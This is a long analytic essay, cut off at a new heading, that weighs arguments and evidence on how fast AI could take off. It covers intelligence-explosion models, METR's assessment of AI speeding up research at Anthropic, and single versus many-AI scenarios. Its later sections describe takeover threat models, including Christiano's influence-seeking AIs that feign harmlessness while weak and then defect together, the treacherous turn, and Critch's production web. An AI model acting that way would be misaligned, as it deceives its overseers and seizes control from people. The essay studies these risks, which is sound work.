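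He also read the history of Go differently. He estimated that going from a skilled human player to one far above the best takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power, which is a real delay when computing power is expensive. Programs had also taken many years to pass through the range of human ability at Go, helped by imitating human players. Byrnes answered that imitation would hinder a brain-like AI, because a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, whereas a system that learned by imitation would start repeating it.

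Another commenter argued that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful. If the brain's method consists of twenty innovations, for example, then an AI with five of them should already do something, and finding the other fifteen could take years. A third commenter thought this didn't follow for people copying a finished brain. Steam engines developed from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes replied that partial versions would exist but would impress nobody, because they would be no better than language models. None of these arguments settles the matter, because nobody knows what the brain's method is.

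Greenblatt gave about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 leading AI chips, or the equivalent, would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. But he gave about 10 per cent to a sudden jump, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, happening before AIs can fully automate AI research, and 20 per cent to one happening at any point before extreme superintelligence. He thought that people in AI safety somewhat underrated this possibility, and although he was one of Byrnes's most careful critics, he agreed with him that attention had moved a little too far away from it.

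Greenblatt thought the old story had also lost ground for a good reason. The gradual view had predicted massive investment in AI before superintelligence, while the old story had made no prediction about it. He counted the investment that followed as evidence of about two to one for the gradual view. Evidence of that strength should lower the old story's probability from 50 per cent to 33 for someone who was undecided, and from 90 per cent to 82 for someone who was fairly sure of it. Neither person would have reason to laugh at the old story. Someone may have other evidence, though, and Greenblatt's own estimate of 3 per cent for the extreme version shows that a person can reach a low figure by argument.

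Studying the systems that exist is reasonable if they are the likely route to powerful AI. Greenblatt thought there was a 65 per cent chance that they were, supposing that general AI arrived before 2035. That leaves about a third for other routes, whereas Byrnes estimated that less than 5 per cent of researchers expect one. But research effort shouldn't simply match the probabilities, because researchers can experiment on language models now, while work on a design that nobody has invented is mostly guesswork and may turn out to be about the wrong thing. Greenblatt also said that most of his own work assumes little about the design, beyond its being an AI that people can train. Ignoring the other third altogether when forecasting how AI will go would be harder to defend.

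One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the dispute depends on whether the rise of language models refuted the views of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. If it didn't, a fast takeoff is plausible now for mostly the same reasons as before. Another complained that Byrnes mixed fairly uncontroversial claims, such as that AI could use computing power and data much more efficiently, with claims that rested only on his intuition, such as that a small and obscure group would get there suddenly. The complaint is fair. The uncontroversial claims are enough to show that language models haven't ruled out the old story, but Byrnes needs the others to show that it is likely.

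### The lone machine is easier to picture

The decline is hard to explain by availability, the tendency to judge dangers by how easily they come to mind. A single machine that turns on its makers is a much more vivid idea than thousands of institutions slowly handing their decisions to software, and novelists and film-makers have used it for generations. If people judge dangers this way, the old story should have been more persuasive than its rivals.

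Tversky and Kahneman give several reasons to expect this. They suggest that when people judge how likely a complicated event is, they consider only the simplest scenarios, in which most things stay the same and few changes interact. Bostrom's chain, in which one AI acts on a world that barely responds, fits that description better than Christiano's gradual loss of influence, which depends on very many companies, governments and AIs reacting to one another. Tversky and Kahneman add that a compelling scenario can keep people from thinking of others that end differently. They also remark that many readers must have felt an accidental nuclear war to be more likely after seeing a film about one.

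In 2008, the year of his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky published a chapter on biases that could distort people's judgement of global risks, including availability and the attraction of detailed stories. He described a 1982 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

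The same mistake could easily have helped the single-AI story. Each step in Bostrom's chain makes the next seem natural, which makes the whole story feel more convincing. But if each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all five is only 33 per cent. Retellings in which an AI turns bedrock into a supercomputer add details that make the story more memorable but less probable. A defender can say that such details are only illustrations and that the AI might win in many other ways. This defends the conclusion well, but readers may still have believed it because of the illustrations.

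Yudkowsky also observed in the chapter that human extinction could come from any of a long list of causes, some of them unforeseen, but that such a list makes an awkward and unpoetic prophecy. By 2020 specialists had spread their expectations over half a dozen scenarios, none of which dominated, roughly as one would expect if they had taken his advice and corrected for the appeal of a good story. On this reading, the single-AI story rose because it came to mind easily, and it declined partly because specialists learned to discount that.

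Supporters of the chatbot explanation can answer that availability works in two ways. Tversky and Kahneman distinguish between remembering examples of an event and inventing a scenario that leads to it. People tend to invent scenarios when an event seems unlike anything in the past. In 2014 nobody had experience of a machine that could hold a conversation about almost anything, so people had to invent scenarios, and the simplest and most dramatic one came to mind most easily. After 2022 they could remember real chatbots, which were polite and made silly mistakes.

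Research on floods supports this answer. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by Robert Kates, who found that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". They worried about losses up to the size of recent floods and hardly at all about larger ones. Yudkowsky drew on similar research in 2008 to argue that experience of small hazards can leave people unprepared for big ones. By analogy, someone whose worst experience of AI is a false answer or a convincing fake video may assume that AI can't do much worse. The emphasis on false information in the 2023 survey of AI researchers would fit this pattern.

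The answer is plausible, but it lets the theory explain both a rise in support for the old story, because the story is vivid, and a fall, because people now have real examples to think of. The theory therefore gets little credit for explaining the one that occurred. The dates also count against it. Most specialists who answered the survey of August 2020 had already lowered their estimates for the single-AI scenario, more than two years before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have started the doubt. They could have turned it into the kind of dismissal that Byrnes describes.

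Laboratory studies of letters can't show how much of this happened. Tversky and Kahneman tested their theory on questions with known answers, and said they were speculating when they extended it to unique events. An experiment on AI would have to separate what people know from what they happen to be thinking about. Researchers could give every participant the same written account of how a chatbot and a program like AlphaZero each learn. The account would need to cover everything participants were going to see, because using either program would otherwise teach them something new about it. Half the participants, chosen at random, would then spend a week using the chatbot, and the other half would spend it losing to the game program. Afterward, all of them would estimate the chance of a sudden takeover by a single AI. If the two groups still gave different answers, familiarity would be the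 likely reason.

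## Does gradual progress so far make a later fast takeoff less likely?

The fast takeoff Byrnes describes depends on an AI design that nobody has invented yet. Language models might cause a fast takeoff without a new design if they took over most of the research that goes into their successors. Their gradual improvement so far is weak evidence against this, because people did nearly all of the research behind it, and how good the AI was had little effect on how much research got done.

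A feedback loop can stay hidden for a long time under those conditions. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and never hires more, and its AI does as much useful work as 10 additional researchers, a contribution that doubles every year. After three years, total research effort has grown from 1,010 to 1,080, which hardly anyone outside the company would notice. After ten years it is 11,240, nearly double the year before. The AI's contribution grew at the same rate throughout, but at first it was too small compared with the humans' work to be noticeable. In a real feedback loop, research effort would accelerate more sharply, because the extra research would also make the AI improve faster.

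Smooth progress so far is about what one would expect whether or not a fast takeoff is coming. It is still informative, because if Christiano was right in 2018 that AI will be mediocre at research before it is great at it, a speed-up should be visible well before any intelligence explosion. By late 2026 people were trying to measure such a speed-up. Past human research also shows how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and AIs doing research would face the same problem.

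### How strong the loop has to be

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used that record to make a forecast. They imagined AI that can do an AI researcher's whole job, from choosing a question to testing the answer, and assumed that the supply of computers stays fixed. Any further progress must then come from better software, which includes neural network designs, training methods and data, and the programs around the trained model. Soon after such AI exists, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would speed up at once. Eth and Davidson asked whether it would then keep speeding up.

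Their answer depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research ever done on the software doubles. In the model, doubling software quality lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, because the easy ideas have gone, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

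If r is 0.7, the exponent is about 0.43 and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, so progress slows down. If r is 1.2, the exponent is about −0.17 and each doubling takes 0.89 times as long, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | First 5 doublings (32-fold) | First 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
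|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 9.9 months | 53 months |
| 1 | the same | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |

With r at 1.2, any number of doublings fits inside 9.2 months, which nobody believes could happen. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, yet the software still becomes 32 times better within ten months. So even a slowing loop could change a great deal in a year if the first doubling is quick. If the first doubling took a year instead of a month, every duration in the table would be twelve times as long, and even an accelerating loop would need more than six years for a thousandfold gain.

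Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast research effort, measured by the number of human researchers, had grown. For example, if software doubled in quality every ten months while total research doubled every fifteen, r would be 1.5. They concluded that r is probably above 1, and that the first AI able to fully automate AI research might produce dramatically better systems within months.

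Others read such evidence more cautiously. Whitfill and Wu (2025) report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues found that the returns to research (r) might be high enough for an explosion, but the evidence was imperfect and varied from field to field. The estimates also cover years when researchers' computing power for experiments grew greatly. Some of the progress credited to the researchers may have come from this extra computing power, in which case r would be lower if computing power were held fixed.

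In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that models of this kind usually describe the cost of running AI labour, so they predict an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. A million copies of a competent researcher would differ from the single mind far beyond any human that people fear. Ord regarded these models as something like a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself cleverer whenever that was more productive.

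### The time it takes to go round the loop

In Eth and Davidson's model, every small gain immediately helps to produce the next one. But a real company has to design, train and test a new AI model before it can do any research, and training alone can take months. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time" and found that it largely determines how extreme the growth can get.

In many mathematical models of an intelligence explosion, AI capability goes to infinity at a finite date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. These models typically make the rate of improvement proportional to capability raised to some power. There is an asymptote if that power is above 1, which is exactly when Eth and Davidson's r is above 1. Ord proved that when improvement comes in separate steps, there can be an asymptote only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough for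 infinitely many steps to fit before that date. Steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink fast enough, since they add up to two years, but steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit.

Whether capability can grow without limit in a finite time depends on how fast the time between AI generations shrinks, much more than on the size of each gain. If that time shrinks fast enough, adding the same fixed amount of capability each generation is sufficient. Otherwise, no finite gain is large enough, even if the gains grow enormously from one generation to the next. Ord thought it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. Eth and Davidson had suggested that AIs could keep finding ways to train their successors faster, but Ord expected training time to reach some minimum.

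His result rules out much less than it may seem to. Suppose each generation takes the minimum time of six months, and four successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. Capability then grows 32,768-fold in two years without approaching an asymptote. Ord expects this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, by default when a strong loop has a minimum cycle time. Yudkowsky passed over this case in 2008, when he argued that self-improvement should either peter out or explode. The lack of an asymptote would probably matter little to people living through such growth. But a minimum cycle time of months makes a takeoff lasting hours or days much less plausible, at least for AIs that improve only by training successors.

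### Whether more researchers help without more computers

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, and experiments use computing power. If a million AI researchers have to share the computers that once served a thousand people, most of them may have nothing useful to do. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out how serious this limit is. They write the rate of software progress as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

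where A is the quality of the algorithms, K the computing power available for research, and L the labour of researchers, human or artificial. The function F combines the two into effective research effort. The exponent φ is above 1 if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve and below 1 if they get harder, λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and θ is a constant.

Whether there is an explosion then depends on how well labour can replace computing power inside F, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, clever planning can make up for scarce computers, and there is an explosion when φ + λ exceeds 1. If it is below 1, computers are a bottleneck. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and two inputs that start equal and have equal weight, even an unlimited number of researchers would only double the effective effort. With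 any elasticity below 1, an explosion would require φ alone to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu found this implausible because a fixed team of humans could then set one off without AI's help.

They estimated the elasticity from the spending of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 suggests that labour and computing power can easily replace each other.

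They then tested a different assumption, that researchers need experiments on nearly the scale of the best current models rather than computing power as such. Those models kept growing, and the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

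So the same data support an explosion on one assumption and rule it out on the other. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They didn't know how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warned that this assumption could make the second estimate in particular badly wrong. No company in the sample had anywhere near a million researchers, so nobody knows whether either estimate would hold at that scale.

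Computing power would limit AI research less if results from small experiments carried over well to large models, because AI researchers could run vast numbers of small experiments on existing computers. The limit would also loosen if AIs learned to extrapolate from such experiments better than people do, a possibility that Whitfill and Wu set aside.

### An outside look at Anthropic

Until late 2026, almost all the public evidence about AI speeding up AI research came from the AI companies themselves. For example, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its staff were contributing eight times as much code per person per day as they had before AI, but that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

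Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems), estimated what that figure might mean for researchers' total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, their output would rise by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times, under a standard economic model. Kwa lowered the estimate to 2.5 because AI tends to write longer code and people ask it for programs they barely need. Research also depends on computers, so its overall pace would rise less. Under a formula Kwa takes from Greenblatt, even a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output would make research only 1.8 times as fast.

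According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

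The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval understates the uncertainty. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

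METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computers was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that some employees put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold in informal polls, and that METR gave these answers little weight. METR had good reason to be cautious, because programmers in one of its earlier trials, Kwa recalls, believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

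Readers can't check the 80 per cent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Others have explained the public part of the data differently. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of brief posts on LessWrong, a pseudonymous writer suggested that Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, which it trains by rewarding correct solutions. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but only in late 2025. Each company sped up once and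 then progressed in a straight line. Epoch AI had also found that three of its four measures of capability accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, while the fourth showed no acceleration.

Another commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a single large jump, when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the public models alone could suggest a jump with no lasting change of pace, but argued that the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. On either reading, Anthropic's progress has become faster. The readings differ over how much, and none of the graphs can show why.

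### What a doubling would mean for the loop

If AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have multiplied the work of Anthropic's researchers by much more than two, as Ajeya Cotra calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Capabilities grow partly because companies use more computers for training and partly because researchers find better software. If the number of computers keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Finding better software takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments is limited, labour has to increase by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times because good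 ideas run out sooner when researchers work through them faster, though she called the figure very uncertain. Greenblatt's formula would require only 3.5 times as much labour to double the pace of research, but it doesn't account for ideas running out.

This arithmetic supports both sides. If Cotra is right, AI has already had an enormous effect on research labour, and in her calculation, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the speed-up compounds. But if a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the pace of progress, bottlenecks are absorbing much of the effort, and AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

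We also can't infer from a doubling whether r is above 1, because replacing a limited number of people with a much larger supply of AI labour speeds up research whatever r is, as the example with r at 0.7 shows. Eth and Davidson's model leaves people out of the research loop, but they are still in it. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), but Anthropic redacted the details of its bottlenecks.

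METR's assessment is better evidence for Christiano's picture than for a sudden jump, because AI has apparently sped up research before being able to do all of it. This early speedup doesn't make later progress any slower, and the loop of AI improving AI could still become self-sustaining.

### A sharper bend at OpenAI

Later in November, a second set of data seemed to show a much larger acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it gets any further training, so lower is better. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), covers 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and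 by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power and data, the decline should have been slowing.

The ratio looks so large partly because loss changed so little in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a lot over those years, but nearly all of the improvement came from training after pretraining. The clearest case in Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, is that of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

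There is also an ordinary explanation for the bend. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) observed that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human discoveries and then used computing power it already had, loss would fall sharply without a feedback loop. gw didn't claim to know that this happened, but thought METR should have listed it as the default explanation. Ord, meanwhile, suspected that the shape of the curve came from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small.

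The capability indexes didn't show the same change in trend as the loss. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, so better text prediction may not bring an equal improvement in problem-solving. Techkoll, the Swedish news site that reported this in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), stressed that it was only a hypothesis. The loss data are good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement, and weaker still that overall capability progress has sped up sevenfold.

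### Reasons to expect a weak loop

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, estimates that the loop of AI improving AI is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, each improvement in AI leads to only a tenth to a fifth as much further improvement. That leads to a still smaller improvement, and so on, and the whole chain adds 11 to 25 per cent to the original gain. AI could still be very useful to researchers and would make each round of progress somewhat larger, but progress would continue only as fast as people, money and new computers drove it.

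A loop this weak is hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with METR's guess that AI accounts for most of a near doubling at Anthropic. AI could give research a large one-time boost as companies adopt it, while each later improvement adds little. Both estimates could then be right, since METR estimated how much AI helps now and Naam estimated whether that help leads to AI that helps even more.

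Google DeepMind's experience fits the weak loop better. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment by the organization.

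Anthropic and DeepMind had both handed over most of their coding to AI, so the contrast between them may mean that writing code was never what held DeepMind back. But the two companies use different indexes, and a 1.4-fold speed-up like the one METR found across all developers would be easy to miss in a noisy series. DeepMind's public position also changed quickly. The News International (November 2026), in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, as calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index tracked over time, and it may reflect newer results or a looser meaning of "self-improvement" that includes any help from AI.

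In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think the pace of AI's effects depends mostly on how fast people and organizations change, and that they change slowly. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence follows.

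Kapoor and his co-authors are most persuasive about the effects that most people will notice. Hospitals, courts and factories have to rearrange their work before they benefit from a more capable AI, however quickly its abilities improved. The argument is weaker against an intelligence explosion inside a single company, which needs to reorganize only its own research. It also doesn't answer Kokotajlo, who had argued that an AI could take control before the economy adopted it. Slow institutions might even make a fast takeoff more dangerous, since they would also be slow to respond. Kapoor and his co-authors want institutional reform, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

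They also describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and was unsure how far it carries over to broader work. Much of AI research is well specified, such as making a training run cheaper, but choosing which idea deserves a month of a large data centre's time is much less so. If AI remains poor at choices like that, every turn of the loop will still need people, and the loop can't go much faster than they do.

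### What to measure next

Anthropic's scores over the next year should help show why they have been rising faster. If the acceleration was the delayed effect of reasoning training, the scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate. If AI is driving a loop that strengthens as the AI improves, the line should continue to steepen. This test requires scores that still have room to rise, and models are approaching the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. METR's quarterly update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

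A better test of r would hold computing power constant. A company could record how much computing power it needs each quarter to train a model to a fixed standard, and compare the savings with the total labour of its people and AIs. If the savings keep pace with rapidly growing labour, r is high. If ten times the labour brings only slightly faster savings, Naam is closer to the truth. Pretraining loss can't serve as the standard by itself. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but cautioned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards.

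A laboratory could settle much of the argument about computing power by randomly giving some research teams more AI labour and others more computing power, then seeing which group finds more improvements. This would estimate the elasticity far more directly than 27 years of company accounts. Comparing teams with AI to teams without it might not be practical, since METR found that developers had become too attached to AI to take part in such a trial. Giving every team some AI help, but in different amounts, would avoid that problem.

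Ord's result is also a reason to track the length of the cycle. According to gw, outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months and that OpenAI's two main pretraining efforts of 2026 were five or six months apart. If AI does more of the research each year while these times stay about the same, takeoff might still be fast, but a takeoff within days would look very unlikely. A drop to a few weeks would be one of the clearest warnings that a faster explosion was possible.

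Outsiders can follow some of this themselves. In an August 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for an acceleration. Open-ended research would need a different test, such as having experts compare research plans without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. But the most useful numbers are inside the companies. Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of its bottlenecks, from which outsiders could have learned the most about r and the limits of computing power.

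## One dominant AI or many?

The loop in which AI improves AI could run inside one company that leaves everyone else behind, or across an industry whose companies all speed up together. Eth and Davidson's r can't be used to predict which will happen, because it measures how much progress research yields, whoever does it. Hanson had called this question of one company or many the real sticking point in 2008. For about ten years afterwards, people who expected many AIs had few detailed accounts of how such a world would work or how it could go wrong.

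### Services in place of a mind

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether superintelligence would be an agent at all. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he observed that writers had usually imagined a very capable AI as a rational mind with goals, an idea that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. He preferred to look at how developers make AI systems and what those systems do. Researchers choose a problem, define what counts as a good answer, and train a system to produce one. The result is a service, which the Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, stops once it has translated the document, whereas the agent in Bostrom's chain pursues an open-ended goal for as long as it can.

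If companies keep adding services, the services together could eventually do everything people can do, including creating new services. One service might design a network, a second train it and a third test it. AI research could then accelerate without any AI improving itself. Companies could still build agents, but an agent that tried to take over would face many AI systems that already existed and were about as capable as itself.

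Language models fit Drexler's description of how companies use AI better than his prediction of what they would build. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave each of six models eleven tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to planning research. The models often fell short, but a single trained model could attempt all eleven tasks, so its general ability didn't come from combining specialized services. People still mostly give such models limited jobs, however.

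### Failures with no single culprit

Drexler mainly describes how AI might develop. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways a world of many AIs could end badly.

In the first, AI makes it much easier to get what people can measure than what they want. A campaign can measure whether it persuaded a voter, but not whether it helped the voter decide well. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports. For a while, people notice such problems and adopt better measures. Eventually the economy becomes too complicated for them to correct without more AI trained in the same way. Many people get richer as they gradually lose the ability to steer, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

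The second way begins with training, which keeps whatever behaviour scores well. An AI that wants influence has good reason to score well, so training may not remove it. While such AIs are weak, they make themselves useful and look harmless. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn spread over many systems. The danger comes once society can no longer recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". In such a failure, a war or a cyberattack disrupts some automated systems, their failure disrupts others, and the influence-seeking AIs stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from whatever comes next. They don't need to have planned this together, since each can respond to the same opportunity.

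Christiano didn't know how often training would produce AIs like this. Training might instil good behaviour early, before an AI is clever enough to fake it. Small failures could also serve as warnings, though he feared that people might become so good at preventing them that no medium-sized failures would occur before the fatal one.

He also admitted that if takeoff were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the single-AI story. AI would have little time to spread through the economy, and the same problems would arise inside one laboratory. So a faster takeoff makes a single winner more likely, even though speed and the number of AIs are separate questions.

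AI researcher Andrew Critch tried to show that many AIs could cause a catastrophe at any speed. In his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies adopt software that manages their staff better than managers do, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until mines, builders and factories form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Courts see no harm in it, because customers get plentiful cheap goods. Eventually, the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

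Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and with banks automating instead of falling behind. The ending stays the same, because competition to produce more drives every version. He uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to continue whichever agents carry out the steps. Correcting or closing one company would achieve little, since another would take its place. In a faster version, automated organizations come to dominate the economy in little more than a year. In another, two countries set up systems to retaliate automatically against an attack, and one system malfunctions.

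Critch's stories combine competition with AIs that have the wrong goals, so they can't show that competition alone would be enough to cause a disaster. The companies' real objectives are whatever training happened to produce while it rewarded productive business practices, which is not quite what anyone wants. The stories therefore don't answer the objection that if each company's AI did what the shareholders wanted, it wouldn't destroy their drinking water.

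### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) relies less on faulty AIs. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without people's work. This dependence is easy to miss because nobody has seen what happens without it. If AI does the work, institutions lose much of their incentive to keep people prosperous, and voting and buying also give people less influence.

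Suppose a country produces goods worth 100 a year. Workers earn 60 of this and owners of capital earn 40, which is close to the split in the United States. The government taxes all income at 30 per cent, so it collects 18 from wages and 12 from capital. An insurance company then lets AI settle claims, hire contractors and choose investments. Its costs fall, and its competitors have to copy it or lose customers. After fifteen years, most industries have done the same. Output has tripled to 300, but total wages have fallen to 30. The government now collects 9 from wages and 81 from capital.

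Workers may be content at first. If the government pays them 50 in grants, they have 71 to spend after tax, compared with 42 before. But their spending falls from 42 per cent of output to 24 per cent, so companies have less reason to produce for them and more reason to build data centres and power stations for one another. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

Suppose taxes on wages used to supply 60 per cent of the government's revenue and now supply 10. A general strike would once have stopped the country, but now it would barely affect production. Companies ask for more land and electricity, and threaten to move abroad if they don't get them. Their demand raises the yearly cost of the same food, housing and heating from 30 to 120. Workers can't afford this, although they have more money than they did at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call this absolute disempowerment.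 To cover the cost, grants would have to rise to 99, which is more than the government's revenue of 90. Voters would have to raise taxes on the companies that now pay for nearly everything.

No AI in this country plans a takeover, and each one may do exactly what its owner asks, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making individual AIs follow their designers' intentions wouldn't be enough.

The weakest part of the story is that nobody fights back effectively during those fifteen years. Jedlička (2026) makes this criticism of Kulveit and colleagues, and of a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complaining that both include only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies organize, strike, pass bans and split into hostile camps, and different countries take different paths. The expectation of powerful AI could itself cause an upheaval before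 the AI arrives. In the invented country, halved wages would probably dominate every election while workers still had plenty of power.

Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and resist, and answered that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. This is a good reason to think resistance might fail, but not that it usually would. One serious difficulty for resistance, which Christiano also mentioned, is that a country that slows down alone may fall behind the others economically and militarily.

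### How a small lead could become decisive

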